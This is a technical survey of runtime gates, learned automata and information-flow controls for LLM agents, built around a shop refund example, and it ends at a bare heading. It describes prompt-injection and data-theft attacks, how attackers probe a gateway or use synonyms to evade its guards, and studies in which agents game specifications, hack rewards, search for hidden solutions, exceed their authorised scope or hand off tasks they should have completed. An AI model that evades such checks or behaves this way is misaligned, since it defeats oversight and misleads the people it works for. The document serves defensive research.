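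The position in the game also depends on another language model, which turns the task and any free-text tool results into formal events. With GPT-4.1 in this role, a Qwen3 agent passed 80% of the tasks in one domain on all three attempts, compared with 2% to 7% with five open models that had no special training for the role. In a retail domain, the choice of model made little difference. MENTOR also checks only tool calls, so Anand and colleagues don't consider it suitable for agents that have to talk with people during the task.

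### Checking a plan before any tool runs

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) looks ahead differently. The agent first writes a plan for the task, and a program checks the plan against the rules before any tool runs. A language model drafts these rules from the policy text, and people correct them.

A plan is a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges are tool calls. Each edge can have a guard on the data collected so far. One of the paper's examples is a plan for cancelling an airline reservation:

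```
look up the reservation
compute the hours since booking
if hours <= 24:  cancel the reservation, then finish
otherwise:       stop, cancellation not permitted
```

The airline also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip. In the paper's notation, slightly simplified, this rule is

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ same reservation ∧ result of c′ = true

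where ≺ means "happens before". No path through the plan includes the flown check, so the path that cancels breaks the rule. SOTERIA rejects the plan and tells the planner which rule failed, so that it can add the missing step.

The verifier also checks that every call meets the tool's preconditions and that the plan can't get stuck. For the second check, the guards g₁ to gₙ at each stage must cover every case that the known facts allow:

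known facts ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

If the plan had one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for bookings more than 24 hours old, the verifier would reject the plan because neither branch would cover a booking exactly 24 hours old.

These checks cover every result that a tool's description allows, so they can catch dead ends. Suppose the shop's agent plans to cancel the order, propose the refund, pay it if the manager approves, and stop otherwise. If the manager refuses, the order is cancelled but the customer gets no refund. The verifier rejects this plan if the shop has written a rule that cancelled orders must be refunded.

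A plan can't contain loops, however. The refund machine's entry for repeated lookups would have to become a fixed number of separate steps.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and the planner sometimes fails to produce a fully verified plan within its eight retries. A runtime monitor therefore also checks each call against the safety rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and can consult the remaining steps of the plan.

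The monitor checks obligations only when the task is complete. If the agent ignored its plan and cancelled the order before the manager had decided, the monitor would allow this, because an early cancellation breaks no safety rule. MENTOR's game is stricter here.

### How well SOTERIA worked

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks from τ²-bench and Toolathlon. No run with SOTERIA broke a rule, while no other method exceeded 93% conformance with any model on any set of tasks. As with Agent-C, the design guarantees full conformance. The result also mostly concerns safety properties, because only two of the 98 rules are obligations. Both require the agent to read a file back after changing it.

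The next table compares SOTERIA with the best alternative. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0%, 60.0% | 20.2%, 35.1% | 2.3%, 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0%, 62.0% | 38.6%, 45.6% | 2.3%, 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0%, 70.0% | 31.6%, 56.1% | 4.7%, 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0%, 88.0% | 46.5%, 90.4% | 11.6%, 18.6% |

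The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The largest, for Opus on the retail tasks, comes partly from tasks where it had failed to act. Without a gate, Opus made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it transferred 23 customers to a human. In one of these cases, it identified the customer, order and product in 11 calls, then transferred the customer instead of making the exchange. With a plan that included the exchange, it completed the task.

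The gains on Toolathlon are less impressive. Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without a gate and 18.6% with SOTERIA. SOTERIA has the higher success rate only because more than half of the completed runs without a gate had broken a rule.

The plan checks also contributed less than the monitor. On the airline tasks with Gemini, success was 32% whether or not the plan was checked. Reusable sub-plans raised it to 38%, and the monitor raised it to 62%. SOTERIA's lead over AgentSpec with GPT-5.4 mini may not be reliable. In five repeated runs with only three planning retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

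Planning cost more when the agent had to write a new plan after each customer message. For GPT-5.4 mini, the average airline task cost 12.5 cents with SOTERIA and 3.1 cents without a gate. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, all four models cost less to run with SOTERIA than without a gate.

### Calls after the plan has finished

SOTERIA also has a strict mode, in which the agent may make only the calls in its plan. If the agent tries any other call before the plan ends, it gets an error listing the available actions. But once the plan has ended successfully, SOTERIA silently drops any further call.

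Dropping a call is sound as far as the rules are concerned. In strict mode, SOTERIA runs only fully verified plans, so the finished trace already meets every rule. A dropped call adds nothing to that trace, so it can't break a safety property or undo a fulfilled obligation.

Dropping an agent's call without telling it can mislead the agent. He and colleagues describe a customer who asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123 and also look up RES456. If the plan covers only the cancellation and the agent then tries the lookup, SOTERIA drops the lookup without returning an error, and the agent may invent the details of RES456.

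An error such as "the plan is complete and this call did not run" would protect the trace equally well and let the agent ask for a new plan. SOTERIA's usual mode doesn't have this problem, because it lets the agent make calls outside the plan if they break no rule.

### Obligations that nobody wrote down

A gate can track only the obligations in its specification, but agents also omit steps that no written rule mentions. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such omissions in SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether agents write secure code. The study considered only runs whose code worked, and used a language model to label the cause of each security failure.

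| Share of working runs | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed the security tests | 75.8% | 80.8% |
| Included a forbidden action | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| Left an obligation unfulfilled | 45.6% | 56.9% |

A run could have both kinds of failure, and the distinction between them depends partly on wording. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" function to a website but didn't add a check that rejects expired sessions. Feng and colleagues count the missing check as an unfulfilled obligation, but one could also say that the agent wrote code that accepts expired sessions.

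They then tested whether models can find omissions in a finished run. Two engineers reviewed 240 runs, half of which had unfulfilled obligations. The best of 14 existing models found 49.0% of these obligations, and none produced a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs that had any. Across five of the stronger models, the share found was 42.8% when at most four actions followed the earliest obligation and 25.5% when more than 16 did.

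A reminder before the end of the run can help. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues interrupted a coding agent the first time it tried to finish each of 186 tasks. Without a reminder, 6.5% of the solutions were both working and secure. This rose to 8.1% with a general request to recheck for security problems, and to 15.1% with a specific list of missing actions from a model trained to find them. The share of working solutions hardly changed. The agent got only one reminder and could ignore it, so this was weaker than refusing to let the agent finish.

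A state machine can track some of these obligations without a model. If an agent creates an unencrypted copy of customer records, the machine can enter a state called "copy exists" and block "done" until the agent deletes the copy, however many actions come in between. The missing session check is harder, because no particular tool call corresponds to it. The agent could edit the right file and still leave the check out, so the gate would need to require a passing security test before "done".

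## Where the permitted sequences come from

A gate stops an early payment only if its specification forbids one. An expert can write that specification, a language model can translate it from a policy document, or a program can learn it from records of earlier runs. Each method produces different mistakes.

### Rules that an expert writes

The designer of the refund table can use knowledge that no document contains. If she knows that each approval covers only one payment, she makes R lead to a final state with no outgoing transitions. She can also leave out a case, as the table does with a manager's rejection, or require an unnecessary order, as it does with the identity check and the lookup.

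Logical formulas are harder to get right than tables. Anand and colleagues cite two studies, one of them a controlled experiment, as evidence that formalising requirements is difficult even for experts. A small omission can change a rule completely. Their travel manual forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km, which they write as

G(short(x, y) → G ¬flight(x, y))

where x and y are the two cities. Without x and y, a single short route would ban flights on every route for the rest of the run. Vendors make such slips too, as in the AWS banking example that used a permit where it needed a forbid.

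### Translating a manual in MENTOR

Many companies already have written procedures, so developers have tried using those as a starting point. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) mentions SOP-Agent, which compiles a standard operating procedure into a decision graph that limits the agent's actions at each node.

MENTOR translates a manual into temporal logic before the agent starts work. Three language-model agents and an ordinary program take part:

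1. The translator reads the manual and the list of tools, then writes the rules.
2. The evaluator writes test traces from the manual, each with calls and their results, and labels them compliant or non-compliant.
3. The conflict checker, which is the ordinary program, applies the rules to the traces and reports every verdict that differs from the label.
4. The translator revises the rules or disputes the label with an argument from the manual, which the evaluator then reviews.
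5. The orchestrator coordinates the exchange and settles any remaining disagreement by going back to the manual.

The loop ends when the rules agree with the labelled traces or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the shop's manual reads "Before paying a refund, verify the customer's identity and get a manager's approval." The translator might write

G(R → (O V ∧ O A))

where O means "now or at some earlier point". The evaluator labels VLPAR and LVPAR compliant, and VLPR and LPAR non-compliant. The formula gives the same four verdicts, so the loop ends.

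But the formula also permits VLPARR, in which the agent pays twice on one approval. None of the four traces contains a second payment, so the checker finds no conflict. Even if the evaluator had considered that trace, it would have had to guess the label, because the manual doesn't cover second payments.

Anand and colleagues therefore treat agreement as some evidence that the rules match the manual, not as proof that they capture every requirement. The translator and the evaluator can also misread a sentence in the same way. That seems more likely when the same model does both jobs, and Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for the whole loop.

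### How often translations go wrong

Anand and colleagues measured translation quality only indirectly, by how well agents worked under the resulting rules. On a set of office tasks such as installing software, a Qwen3 8B agent passed 64% of the tasks on all three attempts under rules written by Claude Opus 5, compared with 34% under rules written by Claude Sonnet. But on retail tasks, it did slightly better with Sonnet's rules (46%) than with Opus's (39%).

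These scores are a rough guide to translation errors, because they also depend on how the gate applies the rules. The same loop, using the same model, also wrote rules for AgentSpec. With those rules, the Qwen3 agent passed 19% of the office tasks on all five attempts, compared with 58% under MENTOR and 28% with no gate. AgentSpec blocks calls without suggesting what to do next, so even correct rules could have produced a low score.

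Two overly strict rules in LEANGUARD's AI-drafted policies accounted for about a tenth of the stopped calls.

A developer could skip the translation and have a model interpret the manual afresh at every call. Anand and colleagues tested one such system, DynaGuard. In one airline run, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it required the customer's confirmation for everything, although the manual requires it only for certain actions. A fixed translation could contain the same misreading, which would then affect every run, but a person could find the faulty formula and correct it once. MENTOR makes this easier by storing each rule with the manual sentence it came from.

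### Draft and review in SOTERIA

SOTERIA, by He and colleagues, relies more on people. A model reads the policy and the tools' input types, output types and descriptions. It then drafts the policy rules and, for each tool, the conditions that must hold before and after a call. People inspect the draft and write any missing rules.

They also go through the policy clause by clause to check that every rule about changing data has at least one formula covering it, provided a monitor could enforce the rule from the tool calls. The work took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. He and colleagues report correcting wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones during an audit, but they don't say how many.

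The clause-by-clause check is better at finding omissions than wrong formulas, but it doesn't look for every omission. For example, a draft would pass without the privacy rule against opening an order before the identity check, because that rule concerns reading data, not changing it.

A program that checks plans against a correct formula can also miss violations. One of SOTERIA's airline rules requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. To check a plan against this rule, SOTERIA tracks which tool supplied each value, but not which call. Suppose a plan looks up reservations RES123 and RES456, then refunds RES123 with the amount from RES456. The plan would apparently pass, because it includes a lookup of RES123 and the amount came from the lookup tool.

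### Learning what is normal

A specification can be built from recorded runs, without a manual. The method comes from intrusion detection, the search for signs that someone has broken into a computer. According to *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026), Forrest and colleagues showed in 1996 that short sequences of system calls can characterise a Unix program's normal behaviour. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. A sequence that never occurs in normal use suggests that an attacker has taken control of the program.

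Researchers later found that harmful behaviour could resemble normal sequences closely enough to escape detection. Dang's system has the same weakness, which he calls the "within-profile exploit". The system doesn't block an attacker who needs only the agent's usual calls in their usual order.

A language model can also learn rules from recorded conversations. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) give a model some harmless conversations and some with an attacker. The model then writes rules about which information an agent may share, must make less specific or must withhold. A person can read and revise these rules, much like a translated policy.

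### From recorded runs to an automaton

Dang's firewall, Praetor, learns a state machine from runs that the operator has verified as harmless, without using a language model. The state machine includes conditions on arguments, and Dang calls it a parameterised automaton.

Each state is the latest tool call and up to three calls before it. In a customer-service agent, "send email after reading the ticket and writing the summary" is one state. If one call directly follows another in a recorded run, the automaton gets a transition between their states. An injected instruction might tell the agent to read a ticket and immediately email its contents to an attacker. If no recorded run went directly from reading to sending, the automaton has no such transition, and the gateway blocks the email.

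Praetor also derives a guard for each argument on each transition:

- For a number, it takes the range of recorded values and extends each end by 5%.
- For an argument with a fixed set of values, it accepts only the values in the record.
- For free text, it converts each recorded value into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It accepts new text whose distance from the average embedding is at most 0.05 more than the largest recorded distance.

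Finally, Praetor removes states that the runs left fewer than three times, because guards based on so few examples are unreliable. Applied literally, this rule would also delete the last state of every run, and then the one before it, so the software presumably exempts final states. For an agent with 15 tools, Praetor produced an automaton with 450 states and 620 transitions from 500 runs.

The automaton permits some sequences that never occurred. Dang intends this because it reduces false alarms, but it can also permit sequences the shop doesn't want. Suppose some of the shop's runs are simple order enquiries, LLLL, which need no identity check, and others are refunds with four lookups, VLLLLPAR. After the fourth lookup, both kinds of run are in the state "lookup after three lookups", so the automaton no longer distinguishes them and permits LLLLPAR. This sequence refunds a customer whom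 nobody has verified, even though every refund in the record began with V.

Praetor also records calls and their arguments but not their results. If the agent asks a manager for approval and she says no, the automaton still permits the payment, because the recorded call is the same as if she had said yes.

### How well the firewall worked

Dang tested Praetor on attacks from Agent Security Bench, with 1,000 attempts for each of five kinds of attack in each scenario. In the three scenarios with structured workflows (customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration), 79.0% of attacks succeeded without a firewall, 12.8% with Aegis and 2.2% with Praetor. Aegis scans calls for dangerous content and unusual frequencies but doesn't track their order.

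With Praetor, attacks succeeded more often against two agents with more open-ended tasks, at 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research assistant. These agents behave less predictably, so the learned automaton has to permit more action sequences. The average attack success rate across all five scenarios was 5.6%.

Restricting the order of tool calls provides only part of the protection. In the customer-service scenario, 42% of the blocked attempts at multi-step data theft needed a tool that was missing from the automaton, so an allowlist would also have stopped them. In the operating-system scenario, which has a larger tool set, the share was 15%.

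The number of earlier calls the automaton remembers greatly affects how well it blocks attacks. Dang built attacks that started with three harmless steps and ended with a harmful one. All of them succeeded when the automaton remembered one earlier call, 45% when it remembered two, and none when it remembered three. A memory of three calls covers the whole harmless opening, so attacks with longer openings would be a harder test. But a longer memory also splits the record into rarer states, which can make harmless tasks fail. With a memory of five calls, 7.1% of them did.

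With the default memory of three, Praetor caused two of 100 harmless test runs to fail (2.0%, 95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7.0%). About two thirds of the blocked calls were part of rare sequences, and the rest had unusual arguments. Training on 5,000 runs instead of 500 reduced the failure rate to 0.2%. Checking a call took 2.2 milliseconds, compared with at least 8.2 for Aegis.

Dang, the paper's only author, offers the code and data on request or in a public repository once the paper is accepted. The harmless runs and the attacks came from different benchmarks, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise.

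### Exact limits on sensitive arguments

To test how well checking the order of calls works on its own, Dang attached 1,000 data-theft attempts to harmless beginnings. Only 14 matched a permitted sequence, and the text guards stopped all 14. But an attacker who can test calls against the gateway learns the permitted order quickly. A program recovered 88% of the permitted transitions with 100 attempts per state.

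The guards therefore matter more against a persistent attacker, and the guard for free text is unreliable. When Dang replaced words in 500 malicious arguments with synonyms, 18% got through, because text with a similar meaning has a similar embedding. To prevent this, Praetor accepts only exact recorded values for sensitive arguments, such as file paths and database queries, which reduced the share to 0.4%. Dang concludes that the final defense depends on these exact lists.

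However, an expert still has to write the most important part of the learned specification, the list of sensitive arguments. The 0.4% figure holds only if that list is complete; otherwise, the 18% still applies.

Exact lists also work better for arguments whose values repeat. A log-reading agent may open the same few folders every day, but a refund agent handles a new order number each time, and an exact list would reject every one. The shop needs to compare the order number in the payment with the one in the approval. Praetor's guards can't make this comparison, because they compare each argument only with values from past runs.

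### The eleventh refund run

Suppose the shop trains such an automaton on ten refund runs, seven of them VLPAR and three VLLPAR. The automaton permits only these two complete sequences. An eleventh customer asks about a parcel before requesting a refund, so the agent would look up the order first and check her identity only after the refund request. The run would be LVPAR, but the automaton rejects the first call because all ten recorded runs began with V.

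The refusal could mean that the agent made an error or that the record has a gap, and the ten runs fit both explanations. The shop may forbid opening an order before checking the customer's identity, in which case the agent was wrong. Or the earlier customers may all have asked for a refund in their first message, so the agent happened to check their identity first each time. The shop's policy determines which explanation is right. If it requires the identity check only before payment, the eleventh run is legitimate and the record is incomplete.

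A small record is likely to have gaps. If one legitimate refund in ten starts with a lookup, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten independent runs will include no such refund. The threshold limits how much a larger record helps. Dang trained on 400 runs in the main test. If a legitimate variation occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 24% chance that fewer than three of the 400 contain it, in which case the automaton would lack it. And if the agent's prompt tells it to check identity first, it is impossible to learn from any number of runs whether another order would be acceptable.

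The refusal does little harm in this case because Praetor stays in the same state after blocking a call, so the agent can still verify the customer and then look up the order. The agent can't recover this way when a numerical guard blocks a legitimate call. If the ten refunds ranged from £12 to £80, the automaton accepts payments from £11.40 to £84, and a legitimate refund of £90 fails however often the agent tries.

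The next table compares the automaton with the hand-written refund table and the translated formula G(R → (O V ∧ O A)), where A means the manager said yes.

| Run | Hand-written table | Translated formula | Learned from ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup before the identity check (LVPAR) | Refuses | Permits | Refuses |
| Three lookups (VLLLPAR) | Permits | Permits | Refuses |
| Two payments on one approval (VLPARR) | Refuses the second | Permits | Refuses the second |
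| Payment after the manager says no | Refuses | Refuses | Permits |

The formula allows too much wherever the manual gives no rule. The learned automaton rejects valid sequences that are rare, and it accepts invalid ones when the violation depends on something it doesn't record.

### When tools or policies change

A learned specification can quickly become outdated when the agent's tools change. When Dang replaced a fifth of the tools at random, the share of harmless tasks that failed rose from 2.0% to 24.0%. Praetor sends blocked calls to a person, who can approve them for the next rebuild of the automaton. After 350 approvals, the failure rate fell to 3.8%. Dang estimates the work at 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence. That may be enough time to recognise a renamed tool, but it is very little time to decide whether to permit an unfamiliar series of calls.

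Changing a policy is more dangerous than changing tools, because it may cause no refusals. Suppose the shop used to pay refunds without approval and now requires it. Old runs without approval still count as harmless, so the automaton keeps permitting VLPR without alerting anyone. Dang's update procedure only adds permitted behaviour, so to tighten the rules, the shop would have to remove the outdated runs from the record and rebuild the automaton.

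The record also needs protection and checking. An attacker who can influence the agent while it is producing training runs may get harmful sequences into the automaton. Dang therefore recommends collecting the runs in a closed test environment with artificial requests. This keeps attackers out, but the record then contains only situations that the people who wrote the requests thought of.

A developer also cannot assume that successful runs were correct. For example, SOP-Bench's scorer passed many runs that had registered patients with the wrong details, and a program that learned from those runs would treat such mismatches as normal.

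Translated and hand-written rules are easier to tighten, because someone can change the relevant formula or table entry. But they can stop working unnoticed when the tools change. MENTOR ties each condition to a named tool, so a rule about "pay_refund" doesn't apply to a new tool called "pay_store_credit" until someone adds it. With default deny, the gate would refuse the new tool until then, and the refusals would alert the developer to the missing rule.

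Recorded runs can serve as tests. After each change to the rules, a program can replay the old runs and list those whose verdict has changed. When the shop introduces approvals, VLPR should appear on that list and VLPAR should not. If LVPAR also appears, the new rules have had an effect the shop may not have intended, and a person can decide whether to keep it before the agent refuses a customer.

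## Can the permitted actions of a learned agent be listed in advance?

Rules written in advance can cover an agent that learned its behaviour from data, because a state machine can define the permitted sequences without listing them. An agent with 30 tools can make 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, different sequences of 20 calls, too many for anyone to review. If one tool obtains a manager's approval and another pays refunds, a machine with two states can refuse every refund that comes before the first approval. It permits about 63% of the sequences, or 2.2 × 10²⁹.

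Whoever writes a state machine must fix, before the run, its alphabet, what its states record about the past, and its rules. The serious version of the objection is that a language model will do things that the alphabet, states or rules fail to capture.

### A shell command as a single event

The refund agent's payment tool takes an order number and an amount, so the gate can check what a call will do before it runs. A shell takes a line of text and executes it as a command. One command lists the files in a folder, another deletes them and another sends them to a stranger, but a state machine that distinguishes calls only by tool name records the same event for all three. A code interpreter presents the same problem because it runs whatever program the model writes. In a browser, the same click can open a help page or place an order, depending on what is on the screen.

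A single guard can cover any number of possible actions, as "amount ≤ £500" does for refunds. Shell commands are harder because the gate would need a way to determine a command's effect from its text. The effect also depends on the files the command uses, and Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that decides, for every program, whether it ever does a given thing.

A command's text can also look harmless because the agent prepared the harmful part earlier. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who spread a destructive task over several plausible requests, so that the last call only combines pieces the agent has already defined. The paper's defence condenses the run so far into a signal that steers the model before it writes its next call. Attack success fell below 8%, compared with roughly 20% to 34% for the strongest competing defence. This steering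 makes harmful calls less likely but, unlike a gate's rule, doesn't exclude any of them.

Sankar and colleagues measured how often their gate, LEANGUARD, stops a call because it can't determine the call's effects. For the DTap tests, they wrote contracts for 199 tools, each stating what arguments a call takes and what it reads or changes. Undetermined effects accounted for 13% of the 24,461 calls the gate stopped in attack runs in six domains, and 15% of the 15,291 it stopped in harmless runs. The causes included general shell commands, tools without a reviewed contract, and market orders without a price, where the gate can't calculate how much money the agent would spend. On τ²-bench, where the agents had 43 narrow tools for customer service, the gate stopped no calls for this reason.

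A developer can replace much of a shell with narrow tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs the tests. The gate can then handle these actions as separate events, but a tool can still do more than its name suggests. If the agent has edited the program under test, running the tests also runs the agent's own code.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), describes a shift from fixed function calls to broader tools, with agents that act by writing code or that operate a desktop with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. It also describes the opposite trend, in which developers specify the state transitions and leave only local decisions to the model.

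### Permitted calls with harmful contents

A state machine can include all the right actions and still record too little about what has already happened. In an experiment in *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent shared calendar information in several steps, each of which its user had authorised. In 22 of 60 runs, the combined disclosures went beyond what the user had consented to. With a guard that compared each step with the declared purpose, this still happened in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total information disclosed prevented all such runs and blocked no legitimate ones. Adding this total to the machine's state is easy, but only once someone has recognised that it needs to be tracked.

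The content of the agent's messages is harder to represent as a state. The refund agent can follow VLPAR exactly and then falsely tell the customer that the bank has charged a fee. It can also give the manager a false reason for the refund, and the gate will then record a genuine approval that she would not have given if she had known the facts.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail tool whose code always makes the same call, send_email(body). The model fills in a fixed template when its instructions are harmless, but copies a password into the message when they are malicious. The code and interface are identical in both cases, so a state machine that records only "email sent" can't distinguish them.

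Some attacks that need no tool call still succeeded against LEANGUARD, such as those that made the agent misstate a diagnosis or ignore an allergy. These were among five categories of direct attack in the medical domain that succeeded 21.4% to 37.0% of the time. In customer-service and travel runs, attacks that Sankar and colleagues judged only by the agent's reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it.

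If messages go through the gate as tool calls, the shop can restrict some of them. For example, "We have paid your refund of £40" could be a template that the gate permits only in s5, with the amount taken from the payment record. If the agent may also write freely, the gate has to check whether an arbitrary sentence is true, and a table of states does not help with that.

### Secrets that one run cannot reveal

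Even a gate that interpreted every sentence correctly could not enforce some requirements on messages, such as the ban on revealing a fraud hold. The sentence "Your refund may take up to five days" reveals a hold if only customers under a hold receive it, and a single run doesn't show what other customers receive.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the general theory. Let T be the set of all traces that a system can produce. An ordinary requirement, or trace property, is a set P of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if

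T ⊆ P

This can be checked one trace at a time, as with the rule against paying before approval. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if

T ∈ H

A hyperproperty is a requirement on a whole set of traces, so whether one trace is acceptable can depend on the others. Noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders observe, is a hyperproperty. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another, because a slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term in 2008, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics that researchers have since developed for such requirements.

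If a gate refuses more calls, it can't break an ordering rule, such as one against payment before approval, but it can break a hyperproperty by causing a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If someone removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret.

The refund agent could have the same problem. Suppose it describes a delay as either "in progress" or "under review", choosing at random, and a new rule then blocks "in progress" for customers under a hold because it would be misleading. Any customer who reads "in progress" can now infer that there is no hold, so removing a permitted message has created a leak.

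Pandey and colleagues apply the theory to a scheduling assistant. Its user lets it share when she is free, but not why she is busy. In one run, a busy hour is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same hour is a confidential interview and it offers slot 11. Her free hours are the same in both runs. In simplified form, the requirement is that for any two runs t and t′ of the same task,

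free(t) = free(t′) ⇒ offer(t) = offer(t′)

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises false alarms can't detect any violation of this requirement. Any run agrees with itself, so a system that produced only that run would comply. The monitor therefore can't flag any run without risking a false alarm.

Nine language models were also tested as judges. When they saw one step at a time, eight never blocked the scheduling example in 30 trials, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked it in three. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the difference in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. The judges were right to approve the separate steps, because offering a free slot is harmless in itself. Different offers in two runs don't prove a leak, since many agents choose partly at random, and an auditor would need many runs to find a pattern. Whether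 current agents leak secrets in this way is a separate question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no sign of it in 80 runs.

The shop can avoid the problem by giving the agent less choice. A rule such as "always offer the earliest free slot" is a trace property, and an assistant that obeys it can't reveal the reason for a busy hour through its choice of slot. However, the gate would also refuse an honest assistant that favours afternoon slots. Pandey and colleagues suggest generating the message from authorised information alone. For refunds, a copy of the model that has never seen the fraud file could write to the customer, though this would mean running a model twice.

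### Tracking where data came from

A gate can also protect a secret within one run by controlling where information may go. *SPA* (2026) describes the standard method, information-flow control. Each piece of data has one label for its sensitivity and another for its trustworthiness. The labels of everything the model has read combine into a label for its context, and the gate checks every call against that label. For example, once the refund agent has read the fraud file, the gate could refuse all further messages to the customer.

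This is a state machine too, with the label as its state. The shop doesn't have to list the ways a model might hint at a hold, because the gate refuses every message from a context that contains the secret. But it also refuses harmless messages, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that a context's label can quickly become too restrictive. A common remedy is to have one model read the risky data and another plan the actions without seeing its contents. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a less rigid version, in which a sub-agent can still use tools after reading untrusted data, but only as far as the labels allow.

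Labels can be combined with rules about order. In *APPA* (2026), the gate's state consists of the label and a record of the effects of successful calls. A tool can require that some effect has already occurred, or that it hasn't. The agent can still bring about a required effect that is missing, but it can't undo a forbidden effect that has occurred. In that case, only a designated authority can grant an exception for a particular call.

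PACE, by Li and colleagues, tracks data more closely by recording which earlier data could have influenced each argument of a call. It separately checks that the user's request authorises the call's effects. It also searches arguments for known secrets, including copies in a fixed set of encodings, but it misses secrets that the model has paraphrased, translated or split up. In a comparison on eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 cases and tied for lowest in 14. An agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points.

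These results show little about the value of tracking data on its own, because Li and colleagues attribute most of the protection to the check on effects. The tested version could also restore a call that the data check had blocked, so it lacked the full guarantee they prove for a stricter version. Tracking copied data wouldn't catch the scheduling leak anyway, because the confidential reason never appears in the offer and only influences which slot the assistant picks.

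### Routes that nobody foresaw

A reviewer can find the calls an ordinary refund program might make by reading its code, because programmers wrote the paths it takes. The program may still do things they didn't intend, as the TLS libraries did when they accepted messages in the wrong order. A language model has no such code to read. Li and colleagues point out that security depends on how an agent behaves in every context an attacker could supply, and no review can list all those contexts.

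Much of an agent's value comes from this freedom. Arunkumar and colleagues contrast older agents, which followed hand-written rules and coped badly with situations those rules didn't cover, with agents based on language models, which can often handle tasks they have never seen. For example, if a customer asks for a refund because a parcel is missing, the agent might check the delivery record and find that a neighbour signed for it. The designer may fail to foresee a useful step like this, just as they may fail to foresee a harmful one.

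Training can also teach a model to exploit gaps in its instructions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines specification gaming as satisfying the literal objective but not its intent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests for it in eight settings. The following table pairs four of these settings with the check a gate would need.

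| Setting | Unintended behaviour | What a gate would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Logs an invalid sale to reach a quota | Guards on the seller, the product and the discount |
| Data entry | Invents a summary of an article that is missing | A check that the source file has any text |
| Customer service | Leaves out the rating link more often when the customer is angry | An obligation to send the link before the end |
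| Email | Hides a message that recommends a different email assistant | A comparison with its treatment of similar messages |

The guards for sales and data entry are simple to write, but only if someone has anticipated the trick. In the email setting, the model is allowed to mark any message "read" or "ignore", so no single decision breaks a rule. The researchers had to compare its decisions with those it made about a message recommending a different Slack assistant.

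Every frontier model tested gamed the specification in most of the settings. Four open models did so 32% to 170% more often after further training in reasoning by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Explicitly telling models not to game the specification, or giving them an option to give up, reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The models included Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, which their makers have since replaced, but newer studies find the same tendency. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which offers agents optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid results reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted work that they had recognised as invalid.

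Both tests measure whether agents take shortcuts that the researchers already knew about. They show that agents will leave the intended route, but they are weak evidence that agents find routes nobody could have listed. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that Baker and colleagues (2025) showed that models trained by reinforcement learning exploit the programs that test their code, and that this behavior carries over to other domains. That finding is also weak evidence that agents find unlistable routes.

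*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) provides better evidence because the study began by accident. While building training tasks for coding agents, Gui noticed that models were searching the project's records for a later version that already contained the solution. He then gave nine coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in an environment with no solution to find. Nearly all the models searched for one anyway, first in the project's history and then elsewhere on the computer. Gui thinks models learned this habit from training tasks that did contain the answer, although the experiment didn't test this. Different models used similar commands, so Gui could classify and list their methods, but only after watching the agents work.

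An agent can also behave unexpectedly without searching thoroughly for strategies. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that reinforcement learning in simple text games made small models settle on the first strategy that earned a reward, before they had discovered the safe one.

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their own agents had gone beyond their authorised scope during evaluations.

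### The reply from default deny

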